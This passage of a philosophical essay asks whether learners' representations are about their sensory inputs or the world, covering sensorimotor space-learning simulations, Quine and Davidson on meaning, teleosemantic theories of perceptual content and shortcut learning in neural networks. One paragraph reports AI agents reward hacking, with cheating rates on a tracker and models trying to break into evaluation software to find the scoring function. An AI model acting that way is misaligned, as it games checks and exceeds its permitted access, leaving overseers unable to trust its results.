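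Finding six independent displacements is also not enough to identify the geometry, because the inhabitants of Poincaré's heated sphere would find six too. They could tell their space from flat space only by combining movements. In flat space, going forward and then left leads to the same place as going left and then forward, but in the heated sphere it generally doesn't. Philipona and colleagues prove that the same kind of data can reveal how displacements combine, but their simulation doesn't work this out. Each of its six commands is an arbitrary mixture of translation and rotation.

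Godon, Argentieri and Gas (2020), in *A Formal Account of Structuring Motor Actions With Sensory Prediction*, take this further step with an agent that moves over a picture. The agent has seven actions: staying put, moving one step in each of four directions, and making a quarter turn either way. For each action, it learns which pixel's value will move to which other pixel, then chains these predictions together. It finds that moving forward then left is equivalent to moving left then forward, and that four quarter turns cancel out. When the experimenters removed the action for moving left, the agent's predictions still contained a substitute: turning clockwise, backing up and turning anticlockwise. Godon and colleagues prove that, for actions that only rearrange the input values, predictions combine in the same way as the actions do. The simulation has no noise, and they leave open whether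 the method will work on real robots.

### Telling movement from deformation

Terekhov and O'Regan use a different procedure, which is easiest to follow in one dimension. An agent has a single light sensor that slides inside its body, and a muscle sense that gives a distorted measure of the sensor's position. Suppose positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 produce muscle readings of 1, 4, 9 and 16. The agent scans the scene and records the brightness at each muscle reading. Then the scene shifts one step to the right, and the agent scans it again. The brightness it first recorded at reading 1 now appears at reading 4, the one from 4 appears at 9, and the one from 9 appears at 16.

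The agent stores these pairs as a function φ. If *f* converts position to muscle reading and the scene moves by *d*, then

$$\varphi_d(p) = f\big(f^{-1}(p) + d\big)$$

The agent knows neither *f* nor *d*. But it gets the same pairs whether it scans a row of lamps or a window, because the pairs depend only on the displacement and the agent's body. It can also chain the pairs. Applying the one-step pairs twice takes 1 to 9 and 4 to 16, which are the pairs for a two-step shift.

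In the main simulation, a retina with nine light receptors slides around a square tray in two dimensions, and eight sensors register its position in a distorted way. The agent scanned a field of 200 lights, jumped and scanned again, and in this way it collected 8,281 functions. Terekhov and O'Regan then gave it three tasks:

- **Recognising a displacement.** After a circle of lights had moved, the agent had to judge whether a circle, a square, a triangle or a star had moved in the same way. One function accounted for the same displacement of all four shapes.
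- **Telling movement from deformation.** The agent jumped to a new position while a circle of lights stretched or shrank by up to half along one axis. It searched for the function that best matched its inputs before and after the jump. If the remaining error was small, it judged that only its own position had changed. With the threshold that Terekhov and O'Regan chose, it was right 90 per cent of the time when the deformation was below half a per cent. The raw inputs are a poor guide here, since a rigid shift can alter them as a deformation would.
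- **Recognising a place.** The agent travelled to a destination in two, three or four legs and chained the functions for each leg. The result matched the function for the direct route, even in a new environment.

The training used only rigid displacements, but this seems to matter little. In pilot runs where the scene also changed shape, the agent found fewer than 3 per cent as many matching pairs, and these varied with the scene, so a rule to discard functions with few pairs would have removed them. Because its retina can slide but not turn, the agent treats the position of things as spatial but not their orientation.

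### Learning a map by predicting inputs

An agent that can recognise displacements may still have no map of the places it can reach. Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues built such a map in *Discovering space* (2018) for a simulated arm with four joints and an eye at its tip. They moved an object made of ten lights to about 4,000 positions, and each time the arm tried to restore its earlier view. It succeeded for 648 positions, and the postures it had used formed a surface. Neighbouring points on this surface corresponded to neighbouring positions of the eye, but the distances between points did not match the distances between eye positions, and the surface curled into a tube.

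To correct the distances, the agent observed each movement of the object from many starting postures. The changes of posture that cancel the same movement should all be equally long, and after ten rounds of imposing this rule, the tube had become a flat sheet. The sheet matched the true positions except for its scale, orientation and other simple stretching or slanting. Straight lines on it corresponded to straight paths of the eye, whereas straight lines on earlier maps had corresponded to curved paths. But the simulation found the cancelling postures by using formulas for the arm's geometry and the object's true displacement, neither of which the agent could have known. The result shows that the information needed to build the map is available in the agent's experience, but not that an unaided agent would extract it.

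Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2019), in *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, trained a neural network to predict the next input from the present input, present posture and next posture. The network first had to convert each posture into three numbers. The experimenters compared these numbers with the sensor's true position, but the training did not reward a match. They ran the experiment 50 times in a simple grid world and 50 times with a simulated arm, whose camera supplied 768 inputs from a room full of objects.

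| How the surroundings behaved | What the network's three numbers captured |
|---|---|
| Moved during each change of posture | Nothing spatial in the grid world, and a rough layout in the room |
| Never moved | Which positions are near each other |
| Moved only between one change of posture and the next | Nearness and relative distances |

The last condition works better because the same pair of views then comes from many different pairs of postures, so the network does best if it treats equal displacements alike. The room was an exception because its walls limited the camera's movements. A posture that reached far to the right never received the views from the far left, and this difference alone carried some information about position.

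This experiment bears on step 2 of the argument. The network corrected itself only against its inputs, yet it developed a map of positions that nobody had supplied. However, the map covers only the position of the agent's own camera within a plane, not the positions of other objects, and it depended heavily on what the agent experienced. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) reports a related effect in navigation, where agents that explore come to organise their predictions differently from agents that pursue reward. Prediction may not be the only way to acquire spatial knowledge. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Li and Liu (2025) rewarded a network only for solving mazes, and it then took nearly optimal paths through mazes it had never seen.

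### An agent that hears only chords

Terekhov and O'Regan also describe an agent whose world doesn't involve space. Its only sensor is a hair cell that vibrates in response to sound, most strongly when a note matches the cell's natural frequency. The agent can change that frequency by stiffening the cell. Its surroundings consist of sustained notes and chords, as in a piano exercise that repeats each chord higher or lower.

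When a chord moves up, the agent can recover its earlier inputs by stiffening the cell, so it can collect matching pairs just as the agent with the sliding light sensor did. The same pairs work for single notes and for chords. The agent acquires notions of displacement, which corresponds to transposing a chord, and of relative position, which corresponds to a musical interval. Its unchanging medium is the musical scale. Terekhov and O'Regan write that, for this agent, a piece of music is like a silent film in which objects appear, move around and vanish.

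They call the agent's notion of space "incorrect" because it doesn't correspond to physical space. They also suggest that our own space could be "nothing but a construct" that simplifies the information from our senses, and that there may be no physical space at all. *Is there something out there?* had already suggested that brains arrive at space, bodies and objects by trying to use a few parameters to account for the dependency between their inputs and outputs. Philipona and colleagues, by contrast, say that their algorithm discovers information about the structure of the world. O'Regan is an author of all three papers, and the mathematics is much the same, so the results can evidently be read either way.

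The sound agent is weaker support for the idea of invention than it first appears. Notes do lie along a single scale, and transpositions combine as the agent's pairs predict. Going up an octave doubles the frequency and going up a fifth multiplies it by one and a half, so doing both, in either order, triples it. The agent would be wrong if it took the notes to be places, but its pairs don't imply that they are. Terekhov and O'Regan's conditions also place demands on the surroundings. The agent must be able to cancel some changes in them, the same changes must be possible whatever the surroundings contain, and these changes must combine in a regular way. An agent can't produce this regularity by summarising its inputs cleverly.

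A sceptic might reply that only the experimenters see any spatial structure here. Pfeifer and Scheier (1998), in *Representation in Natural and Artificial Agents*, warn against mistaking an observer's description of behaviour for the mechanism behind it. They describe small robots that gather scattered styrofoam cubes into a few clusters in about 20 minutes. The robots' only rule is to turn right when something stimulates the left side, and left when something stimulates the right, but an observer might think they plan to tidy up. The warning seems to apply less to Terekhov and O'Regan's agent, because it stores functions that correspond one to one to displacements and uses them to decide whether a shape has changed.

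### Does structural realism reconcile the readings?

Structural realism is the view that science can tell us how things in the world are related to one another but not what they are like in themselves. The philosopher John Worrall revived it in 1989 and traced it to Poincaré. It offers a compromise, since an agent's functions may be a compact summary that the agent made itself and still share the structure of displacements in the world. The simulated rat fits this description. Its only surroundings were the equations in a computer program, and it found six displacements because those equations describe three-dimensional Euclidean space. As one would expect from step 3, a rat with similar senses in a real room would find the same six, and neither rat could tell which situation it was in.

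The mathematician Max Newman raised a standard objection to views of this kind against Bertrand Russell in 1928. Any collection of things, if it has enough members, can be arranged to exhibit any structure. Knowing only that the world has a certain structure therefore means knowing little more than how many things it contains. But the rat also knows which of its own commands cancel which changes in its inputs, and an arbitrary arrangement of the world's contents would not make those commands work. The compromise can therefore answer this objection, but only by including the agent's actions in the structure it knows.

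What an agent learns about space depends on what it can do. Laflaquière and colleagues point out in *Discovering space* that their agent, whose arm moves only in a plane, would build a two-dimensional map even if objects also moved in depth. It would treat movement in depth as a change in the objects' state, much as people see a rotating four-dimensional cube as a solid that changes shape. An agent that could adjust the sensitivity of its eye would make the opposite error. Because it could cancel a change in the overall light, it would treat brightness as an extra dimension of space. No agent of this kind can discover the unit of length that an outside observer uses.

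Structural realism therefore reconciles the two readings only in a modest form. The agent learns the structure of the outside changes that its own actions can cancel, which may be more or less than the structure of physical space. A defender of the strong claim can correctly point out that the agent identifies these changes entirely by their effects on its inputs, since a change counts as cancelled when the old input returns. But it would be odd to conclude that the six displacements are facts about the rat's 300 inputs in particular, because the rat would find the same six if its eyes, ears and whiskers were replaced with quite different sensors that gave access to the same information.

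## Whether learned states are about the stimulus or the object

People resemble the simulated rat in that no two of them have the same receptors, yet they can learn the same facts about their surroundings and use the same word for a rabbit. This casts doubt on step 4, the claim that what a learner learns is about its inputs. If each person's words were about the firing of their own receptors, it is hard to see how two people could talk about the same thing.

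### Quine's field linguist

Quine came close to step 4 in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever studied. A rabbit runs past and somebody says "Gavagai". The linguist can try out "Gavagai?" in different circumstances and note when people assent or dissent. Quine defined the *stimulus meaning* of a sentence, for a given speaker, as a pair of sets: the stimulations (patterns of triggered receptors) that would prompt the speaker to assent, and those that would prompt dissent. Quine thought the linguist should match stimulations, not animals, because a good fake rabbit would also prompt assent, while a real one in poor light might not.

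The definition suits *observation sentences*, such as "It's raining", which competent speakers agree on at once when they witness the same scene. A theoretical sentence, such as "Neutrinos lack mass", is linked to stimulation only through the observation sentences it implies together with other theoretical sentences.

Another of Quine's arguments seems to favour step 4. As Greimann (2005) explains in *Davidson's Criticism of the Proximal Theory of Meaning*, we can systematically change what words refer to without changing which stimulations go with which sentences. For example, let every name refer to the place its bearer occupies, and let "is white" apply to places that contain something white. Every sentence is then true or false in the same circumstances as before. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which scheme of reference is correct, and that our theory of the world requires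 only that the world produce the stimulations the theory predicts.

This freedom resembles the relabelling that the theorems about hidden causes still allowed. But it doesn't mean that we are talking about our inputs, because we can reinterpret the words "receptor" and "stimulation" in the same way. If stimulations can't settle whether a sentence is about rabbits or places, they can't settle that it is about receptors either.

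### Davidson's warthog

In 1990 the philosopher Donald Davidson called Quine's account a *proximal* theory of meaning and urged him to adopt a *distal* one, in which the meaning of an observation sentence depends on the objects and events that prompt people to assent to it.

Davidson argued that the proximal theory leads to scepticism. A man's senses might work so differently from yours that a warthog gives him the stimulations that a rabbit gives you. When a warthog trots by, he says "Gavagai!" If you go by stimulus meaning, you should translate this as "Lo, a rabbit", so he has said something false. A more thorough rearrangement of his senses would make him wrong about nearly everything, even though you had translated him correctly. He could translate you just as correctly and conclude that you were wrong, and neither of you would have reason to trust your own view. The distal theory avoids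 this because it takes "Gavagai" to mean "warthog", since he assents to it when warthogs pass, and so what he says is true.

Greimann objects that Davidson combines a proximal theory of meaning with a distal standard of truth. If stimulations determine meaning, they should also determine truth, so "Lo, a rabbit" is true whenever the speaker receives a stimulation that would prompt the speaker to assent to it. The man with the warthog is therefore right, and so is a brain in a vat that receives all its stimulations from a mad scientist.

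This reply removes the scepticism but leads to what Greimann calls "semantic solipsism", in which the truth of "Snow is white" depends entirely on the speaker and not on snow. The logician Gottlob Frege had raised a similar complaint against the view that words refer to ideas in the speaker's mind. If "the Moon" referred to a different idea for each speaker, one astronomer could say that the Moon has an atmosphere and another could deny it without disagreeing. Greimann considers semantic solipsism as bad as scepticism, because it undermines communication in science. Step 4 also amounts to semantic solipsism when applied consistently, because it implies that a person who sees Quine's fake rabbit and says "rabbit" has made no mistake.

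### Sharing a sentence without sharing receptors

A more immediate problem for Quine was that he defined stimulation by which of a person's receptors are triggered, and two people's receptors don't match one for one. In *Word and Object* he had assumed that two people could have the same stimulation. In a 1965 article, which Vilardo (2022) discusses in *Between the Proximal and the Distal*, he called the assumption of matching receptors absurd and said that it "surely ought not to matter" whether they match. But if stimulations are private, stimulus meanings are too, and no two people mean the same thing by "rabbit".

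In *Davidson's objections to Quine's empiricism*, Bergström proposes, as a repair, that the meaning of an observation sentence is the speaker's disposition to assent to it on some occasions and dissent on others. Stimulus meaning determines this disposition in each speaker, but people with different receptors can have the same disposition. Davidson had already dismissed repairs of this kind as a distal theory "in transparent disguise", because two speakers' dispositions match only if the same outside events prompt both speakers. Bergström replies that outside causes can change while the meaning stays the same. A man who looks out of the window may say "It's raining" when somebody is watering the lawn, and he still means what he always means by the sentence.

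Bergström's other example is a man who learns the word "red" in the usual way and later puts on spectacles that make green things stimulate his eyes as red things used to. A distal theory seems to imply that his word "red" now means green. Bergström finds it more natural to say that the man still means red and is wrong about the colours of things.

Both examples count against the idea that a sentence is always about whatever causes someone to say it. Neither supports step 4, because the first man is wrong about the weather and the second is wrong about the colours of objects. A distal theorist can also account for the examples by counting only the causes present when the speaker learned the sentence.

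A defender of the proximal theory could instead tie meaning to the light and sound within about a centimetre of the speaker's body. Two people with different eyes can receive the same pattern of light, so this makes meanings public again. But the defender has moved the boundary outside the skin to get the right answer about communication, and someone with a different purpose could move it again.

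Quine eventually stopped requiring that speakers share stimulations. He relied instead on empathy, since parents and linguists are good at imagining what another person can perceive. He also relied on a "pre-established harmony" that natural selection produced. If two scenes strike one person as similar, they will probably strike another person as similar too, even if the two people's receptors fire quite differently. Quine then wrote that what two observers agree on is "the shared distal subject matter", and he described his position in semantics as just as distal as Davidson's. He remained interested in receptors, but now to explain how people get from sensory evidence to science.

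Interpreters still disagree about how much Quine's view changed. Vilardo finds both theories in *Word and Object* and suggests that Davidson's criticism was one of the main reasons for the later revisions. In Vilardo's view, Quine gave outside objects only a causal role and never answered Davidson's question about what determines meaning. Marvan (2007), in *The Davidson – Quine Dispute on Meaning and Knowledge*, argues that Quine used stimulations to help explain how communication works, never to determine what sentences are about. On both readings, Quine ended up holding the weak claim without step 4, since he kept all evidence at the receptors but treated observation sentences as being about rabbits and rain.

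### Why causes and correlations are not enough

Speakers can correct one another, which might explain how their words come to be about shared objects. Philosophers have therefore also looked at animals without language, especially the toad. T5(2) cells in the toad's midbrain fire when something small and elongated moves lengthwise, as a worm does, and the toad then usually tries to catch it. A strip of cardboard moving the same way also makes the cells fire, but food with the wrong shape or movement does not.

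There is some dispute over whether the firing represents a worm, something edible or just something with a certain shape and movement. All three answers assume that it represents an object in front of the toad. But the worm affects the cells through reflected light, an image on the retina and signals in the optic nerve, and each of these also causes the firing. The *distality problem* is to explain why the state is about the object and not one of these nearer causes. Someone who accepts step 4 would answer that the state isn't about the object.

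On the simplest causal theory, which nobody defends, a state is about whatever reliably causes it. This doesn't settle whether the state is about the worm or the image. It also makes error impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives an example in which Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. If her belief is about whatever causes beliefs of that type, then it is about "a cat or a small fox", so it counts as true.

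Some philosophers and cognitive scientists, including Chris Eliasmith, Marius Usher and Robert Rupert, have tried to use statistics to determine what a state is about. In Usher's version, a state is about the thing that makes it most probable, provided that no other internal state is a better sign of that thing. This usually picks out one thing, but Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, object that it will be the wrong one. For example, activity in a region of the human brain that responds to faces probably has a stronger statistical link with earlier activity in the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes, than with faces. The theory would then imply that the region represents the thalamus rather than faces.

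A counterpart of the data-processing inequality explains why this keeps happening. An internal state *M* that the world *W* affects only through the input *S* carries no more information about *W* than it does about *S*:

$$I(W;M) \le I(S;M)$$

For example, suppose a worm in front of the toad produces a worm-shaped image nine times in ten, such an image makes the cells fire nine times in ten, and the cells never fire without the image. The chance of firing is then 90 per cent given the image but only 81 per cent given the worm. So anyone who thinks a state is about its strongest correlate will end up close to step 4.

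Eliasmith replies that we should exclude anything connected to the state by a computation inside the brain. Artiga and Sebastián answer that this rule still leaves the light outside the eye as a candidate and wrongly excludes cases where one brain state does represent another. Many people also define computation in terms of representation, which would make the rule circular.

Correlation is also a weak guide to content when mistakes are common. Drone flies are harmless but look like honeybees. Suppose a predator meets 60 drone flies for every 40 bees, and both trigger its avoidance with a probability of 0.6. Then flies cause 60 per cent of its alarms, which would suggest that the alarm is about flies. But that would make it hard to explain why the predator refuses harmless food. Artiga and Sebastián add that we shouldn't be able to change what an animal's state is about just by killing some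 bees. They suggest that a theory of content needs function as well as, or instead of, information.

### Means and ends

A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood and natural selection favoured them for it. A damaged heart that pumps nothing still has this function. *Teleosemantic* theories, which explain content by function, explain error in the same way. A state can have the function of corresponding to something and fail to correspond to it.

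The philosopher Karen Neander applied this idea to perception. In her theory, a perceptual state is about whatever the system that produces it has the function of responding to. A system responds only to what causes it to act, and a worm's nutritional value has no effect on a toad's eye. She therefore held that T5(2) firing is about something small and elongated that moves lengthwise, so a toad that snaps at cardboard has not misperceived it.

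Function alone doesn't solve the distality problem, though. Natural selection favoured toads that responded to worms, but they did so by responding to images, so their visual systems have both functions. Neander's solution is that the state is about the end rather than the means. Toads responded to images as a means of responding to worms, not the reverse, so the state is about worms. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* describes the same asymmetry in terms of information. A worm-shaped image carries information that there is a worm, but a worm carries no information that there is an image, since it may crawl past when no toad is looking.

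The philosopher Peter Schulte objects that Neander's rule makes perception represent things too far from the senses. Suppose some insects turn red when they eat potassium, and toads evolved to snap at red insects because they need potassium. Responding to red was then a means of responding to potassium, so Neander's rule implies that the toad sees the insect as rich in potassium. Neander wanted perception to represent only visible features, so this is a problem for her theory. But it doesn't help anyone who accepts step 4, because the potassium inside an insect is even further from the toad's retina than the insect's surface is.

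### The same object at half the distance

Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, bases a different solution on *perceptual constancy*, the ability to track a stable feature of an object while the stimulation from it changes. When a friend walks towards you, the image on your retina grows, but your friend seems to stay the same size.

An object of height *h* at distance *d* produces an image that covers an angle of

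$$\theta = 2\arctan\frac{h}{2d} \approx 57.3^\circ \times \frac{h}{d}$$

so halving the distance roughly doubles the image:

| Distance | Image of an object 1 cm high | Image of an object 2 cm high |
|---|---|---|
| 28.6 cm | 2° | 4° |
| 14.3 cm | 4° | 8° |
| 7.2 cm | 8° | 16° |

A 4° image may come from a small object nearby or from one twice as tall and twice as far away. To tell them apart, a visual system also needs a cue to distance, such as how the lens is focused. It can then estimate the object's height by multiplying the distance by the angle and dividing by 57.3, which gives about 1 cm for every entry in the first column of images. According to Schulte, the toad's cells normally respond to an elongated object 1 cm high whether its image covers 2° (about 29 cm away) or 32° (less than 2 cm away).

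Schulte argues that an object of the right size is present every time the cells fire normally, whereas no single type of image is. The visual system's function is therefore to respond to the object rather than to any particular image. Balthazar points out in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* that this depends on the toad's history. If every worm that toads' ancestors caught had been 14.3 cm away, a 4° image would have been just as constant a cause as the worm.

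Somebody could still say that the state is about "a 2° image or a 4° image or an 8° image", and so on. Schulte therefore adds that a perceptual state is about its most natural normal cause, the one we can describe with the fewest alternatives. If two causes are equally natural, the state is about the nearer one. On this account, the toad with the potassium-rich insect sees something red.

Garson considers the requirement of naturalness ad hoc and prefers an older proposal by the philosopher Fred Dretske. A kangaroo rat may recognise a rattlesnake by sight or sound and later learn to recognise one by smell. Since the rat can keep learning new signs, no fixed list of stimuli captures what its state is about, but "rattlesnake" does. Schulte (2022) replied in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* that this proposal has an empirical problem and a problem with response functions that change.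 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that requiring an animal to learn seems to rule out determinate content for innate perceptual systems. A toad that hatched with a complete prey detector would then have no definite perceptions of prey.

### A constant in the input

Balthazar's more serious objection to Schulte is that something in the stimulation may also stay constant. Suppose a white surface reflects all the light that falls on it, a grey one next to it reflects half, and together they fill an animal's field of view. Suppose also that the animal's visual system treats the brightest region as white and judges the rest by comparison with it.

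| Lighting | Light from the white surface | Light from the grey surface | What looks white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, strength 6 | 6 | 3 | The white surface |
| Even, strength 3 | 3 | 1.5 | The white surface |
| Uneven, 3 on white and 9 on grey | 3 | 4.5 | The grey surface |

The animal has colour constancy in the first two cases, because the white surface looks white even though the light from it has halved. By Schulte's reasoning, its state should be about the surface. But the state also occurs only when one region of the incoming light is brighter than the other, which is a single condition rather than a long list of alternatives.

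Against the objection that the whiteness of a surface is more natural than a relation between two regions of light, Balthazar argues that some relations, such as distance, are as natural as any property. The colours of surfaces also often depend on relations. For example, an electron absorbs light of a given energy only if there is a vacant level exactly that much higher than its own. Very different physical mechanisms can produce the same tendency to reflect certain light, so this tendency looks like a list of alternatives rather than something simpler.

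A more general version of the objection applies to every perceptual system. If an internal state depends only on the inputs, there is always some condition on the inputs that holds exactly when the state occurs. For the toad, the condition might be that the angle of the image multiplied by the eye's signal for distance falls within a certain range. Constancy mechanisms can't remove this condition, because they also work only on the inputs. Schulte's argument is still fairly convincing for size, since the combinations of angle and focus seem to have little in common except that objects of the same size produce them. It is less convincing for brightness, because the constant feature of the light is so simple.

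Neander's distinction between means and ends survives this objection. Natural selection favoured a response to the brightest region because it helped animals respond to white things, not the other way round. The philosopher Ruth Millikan draws a similar distinction based on how an animal uses its states. A frog that darts out its tongue to catch a fly benefits only if there is food there, so Millikan holds that the frog's state is about food rather than light or a retinal image.

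This approach can also give strange results. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, some of which inherit a mutation that makes them enjoy the sight of red. These kimu climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise, and so escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan's theory implies that from the hill they perceive the absence of snorf. Pietroski objects that they would run into a crowd of snorf to see a red flag. Neander's theory gives the more intuitive answer that they see red. Both theories, however, imply that the kimu see something outside their eyes.

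### Burge and the beginning of objectivity

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge argues that constancy separates perception from mere sensitivity to stimulation. An organism with perceptual constancies can represent features of things as distinct from the changing stimulation they cause, and Burge thinks objective representation of the world begins with this ability. In his view, it requires neither language nor a concept of objectivity, so many animals achieve it. Davidson, by contrast, thought that nobody could have the idea of an objective world without communicating with others.

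Dretske described ocean bacteria containing tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can survive. Somebody who holds a bar magnet above them can lead them up to their deaths. The bacteria have then made a mistake if the magnets' function is to find places without oxygen, but not if it is to follow the local magnetic field. Dretske thought both descriptions were plausible. For Burge, the bacteria can't misperceive anything, because they merely register and follow a stimulus, which isn't perception.

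Burge's position is less vulnerable to Balthazar's objection than Schulte's is, because Burge relies on the fact that scientists explain vision as a way of finding out about size, distance and colour, rather than trying to work out what a state is about from causes and functions alone. The drawback is that he takes the idea of representation for granted instead of explaining it in other terms. Burge also complains that teleosemantic theories find representation in too many places. In *Perceptual representations* (2015), Schulte replies by combining some of Burge's insights with a theory based on the function of the system that produces a state. He argues that the combined theory avoids Burge's complaint.

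### What it would cost to keep step 4

Someone could defend step 4 by claiming that a state can't be about one situation rather than another unless the learner can tell them apart. A toad can't distinguish between a worm, a suitable strip of cardboard and a perfect moving picture, so its state would cover all three and be correct in each case. But then a learner whose senses and brain were working properly could never misperceive anything, because a learner can't distinguish a completely convincing illusion from the real thing. The animal that sees the grey surface as white in the uneven lighting would be right, because the light from that surface really is brighter.

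Step 4 reclassifies most of what psychologists call illusions as accurate perception, but malfunctions could still count as errors. For example, a frog with damage to its thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, although the image on its retina is nothing like the image of a fly.

A more attractive way to keep step 4 is to say that a state is about the further inputs it leads the learner to expect. The toad that snaps at a picture of a worm expects a certain feeling in its mouth and doesn't get it. This is Ring's view of knowledge as prediction, and it allows for many ordinary illusions. The animal in the uneven light would discover its mistake if somebody moved the lamp. However, we can't say which expectations go with a state without assuming normal conditions of perception, which is the difficulty Chisholm raised. The proposal also leaves out any error that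 never leads to a surprise. If the gauge on the robot's dry tank always sends the readings of a full one, then on this proposal the robot's state is correct, even though no water comes out when its owner turns on the tap.

Rejecting step 4 also creates a problem. If natural selection or learning determines what a state is about, then its content depends on the past. Suppose two toads are alike in every cell, but one had ancestors and the other came together by chance a moment ago. A theory like Neander's implies that only the first sees anything. A defender of step 4 may reasonably find this harder to believe than the loss of a few illusions. For a robot, the relevant past is its design and training. Two robots with identical circuits could therefore be in the same state when a float sticks, and that state could be false in the robot designed to track the water but true in the one designed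 to track the gauge.

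## Rules, shortcuts and world models in trained networks

Engineers judge the rules a neural network learns by what they wanted it to track, much as one would judge those two robots. A *shortcut* is a learned rule that succeeds on the training inputs but fails where the intended rule would succeed. Networks often learn shortcuts, which would support step 4 if shortcuts were rules about inputs and intended rules were rules about the world, but the best-known cases don't fit that division.

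### Cows on grass

Suppose a programmer trains a network on 1,000 photographs to say whether a picture contains a cow. In 500 of them a cow stands on grass, and the other 500 show neither cows nor grass. The rule "cow shape" gets every picture right, and so does the rule "green background". More photographs from the same source won't separate the two rules, because both will again do equally well. A photograph of a cow on a beach or of an empty meadow would separate them. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) report in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that real networks misclassify cows on beaches and may label a green hillside with no animals on it a "herd of grazing sheep".

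"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" sorts decision rules into nested groups. Some rules fit the training data, and some of those also fit new examples from the same distribution, which is what most benchmarks test. Fewer still, including the intended rule, also work on examples that differ systematically from the training data. A shortcut is a rule that passes the benchmark but fails on these last examples.

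In their toy experiment, every star in the training images was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon at the top left or bottom right. A network could tell them apart by shape, by counting white pixels (the stars were bigger) or by location. A simple network learned the location rule, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted shape. A convolutional network, which applies the same operations to every part of an image, could not have learned that rule. All three rules fit the training data, so the one a network learned depended on the assumptions built into it.

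### Whose task?

The network that learned "green background" made no mistake on any photograph it received. Its rule is a shortcut because the programmer wanted it to detect cows. Someone training a pasture detector on the same 1,000 photographs would call "cow shape" the shortcut, and could reveal it by testing the network on the same empty meadow. Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and that the network in their toy experiment could not have inferred it from the training data.

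Whether a rule is a shortcut can depend on what its answers are used for. Given a photograph of a life-size plastic cow outside a butcher's shop, the shape rule answers "cow". That is an error for a farmer who wants to count animals to milk, but a success for a driver who wants a warning about anything that size in the road. So shape may itself be a shortcut for the farmer and not for the driver, even though the pixels are the same for both. A defender of the strong claim might reply that a shortcut is still a matter of inputs, since it is a rule that gives the wrong answer on further inputs, but the inputs alone don't determine which answers are wrong.

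Animals provide similar cases. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, which surprised the experimenters because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint. The smell was an unintended cue for the experimenters, who wanted to study colour vision, but it worked perfectly well for getting the rats through the maze.

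### Many rules with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe how training selects among rules like these. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. If the procedure selects only for performance on that data, its choice among them is arbitrary and may depend on the random seed, the number that sets the network's starting weights.

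D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records. In each area they trained several predictors, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The predictors had equivalent scores on ordinary held-out data. The researchers then ran *stress tests*, which might compare groups of patients, use pictures from a different source or alter one detail of an input. The predictors differed from one another on these tests, and there were signs of underspecification in every area.

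These differences help diagnose a failure. If the training data favour a shortcut, every copy of the network should take it. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The surgeons may have known things the pictures didn't show, so the best predictor for those pictures would use the ink. More pictures from the same clinics would only reinforce the shortcut. If the copies fail in different ways, as a set of cow detectors might, the data probably fit several rules about equally well, and a few well-chosen pictures could rule out the wrong ones.

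### A hospital in the pixels

The classic case in medicine is a 2018 study by John Zech and colleagues. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems and trained networks to detect pneumonia. About 34 per cent of the scans from Mount Sinai Hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health. One network trained on scans from both places scored 0.93 on new scans from the same two places, but only 0.82 on scans from Indiana University. The score is the chance that the network ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

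The two training hospitals differed so much that ranking the scans by hospital alone, with no information from the lungs, would have done well, scoring 0.86. Networks could also identify the hospital system almost perfectly from cues such as a metal token that technicians placed on the patient before the scan.

This matters for step 4 because the hospital, the grass, and the paint in the maze are all hidden causes. In each case, the learner used its inputs to track something in the world, though not what the people training it wanted. Learning a shortcut is therefore no better evidence that learners are confined to their inputs than learning the intended rule would be.

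By 2026, developers were seeing a related problem in AI agents that carry out tasks on computers. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines *reward hacking* as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent", which again compares behaviour with what somebody wanted. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Rates ranged from 0.8 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* mentions models that tried to break into the evaluation software to find the scoring function. Such a model may have learned more about its surroundings than one that completes the task as intended.

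### A board the network never receives

A network that identifies a hospital by its metal token is using a fairly simple sign. Researchers have used the board game Othello to test whether a network can recover a hidden cause with more structure. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. A transcript of the game lists only the squares played, up to 60 of them.

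In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It learned to predict the next move and nearly always chose a legal one, though it had been given neither the rules nor a picture of the board. They then trained *probes*, small programs that estimate some quantity from a network's internal activity, and these could reconstruct the positions of the discs.

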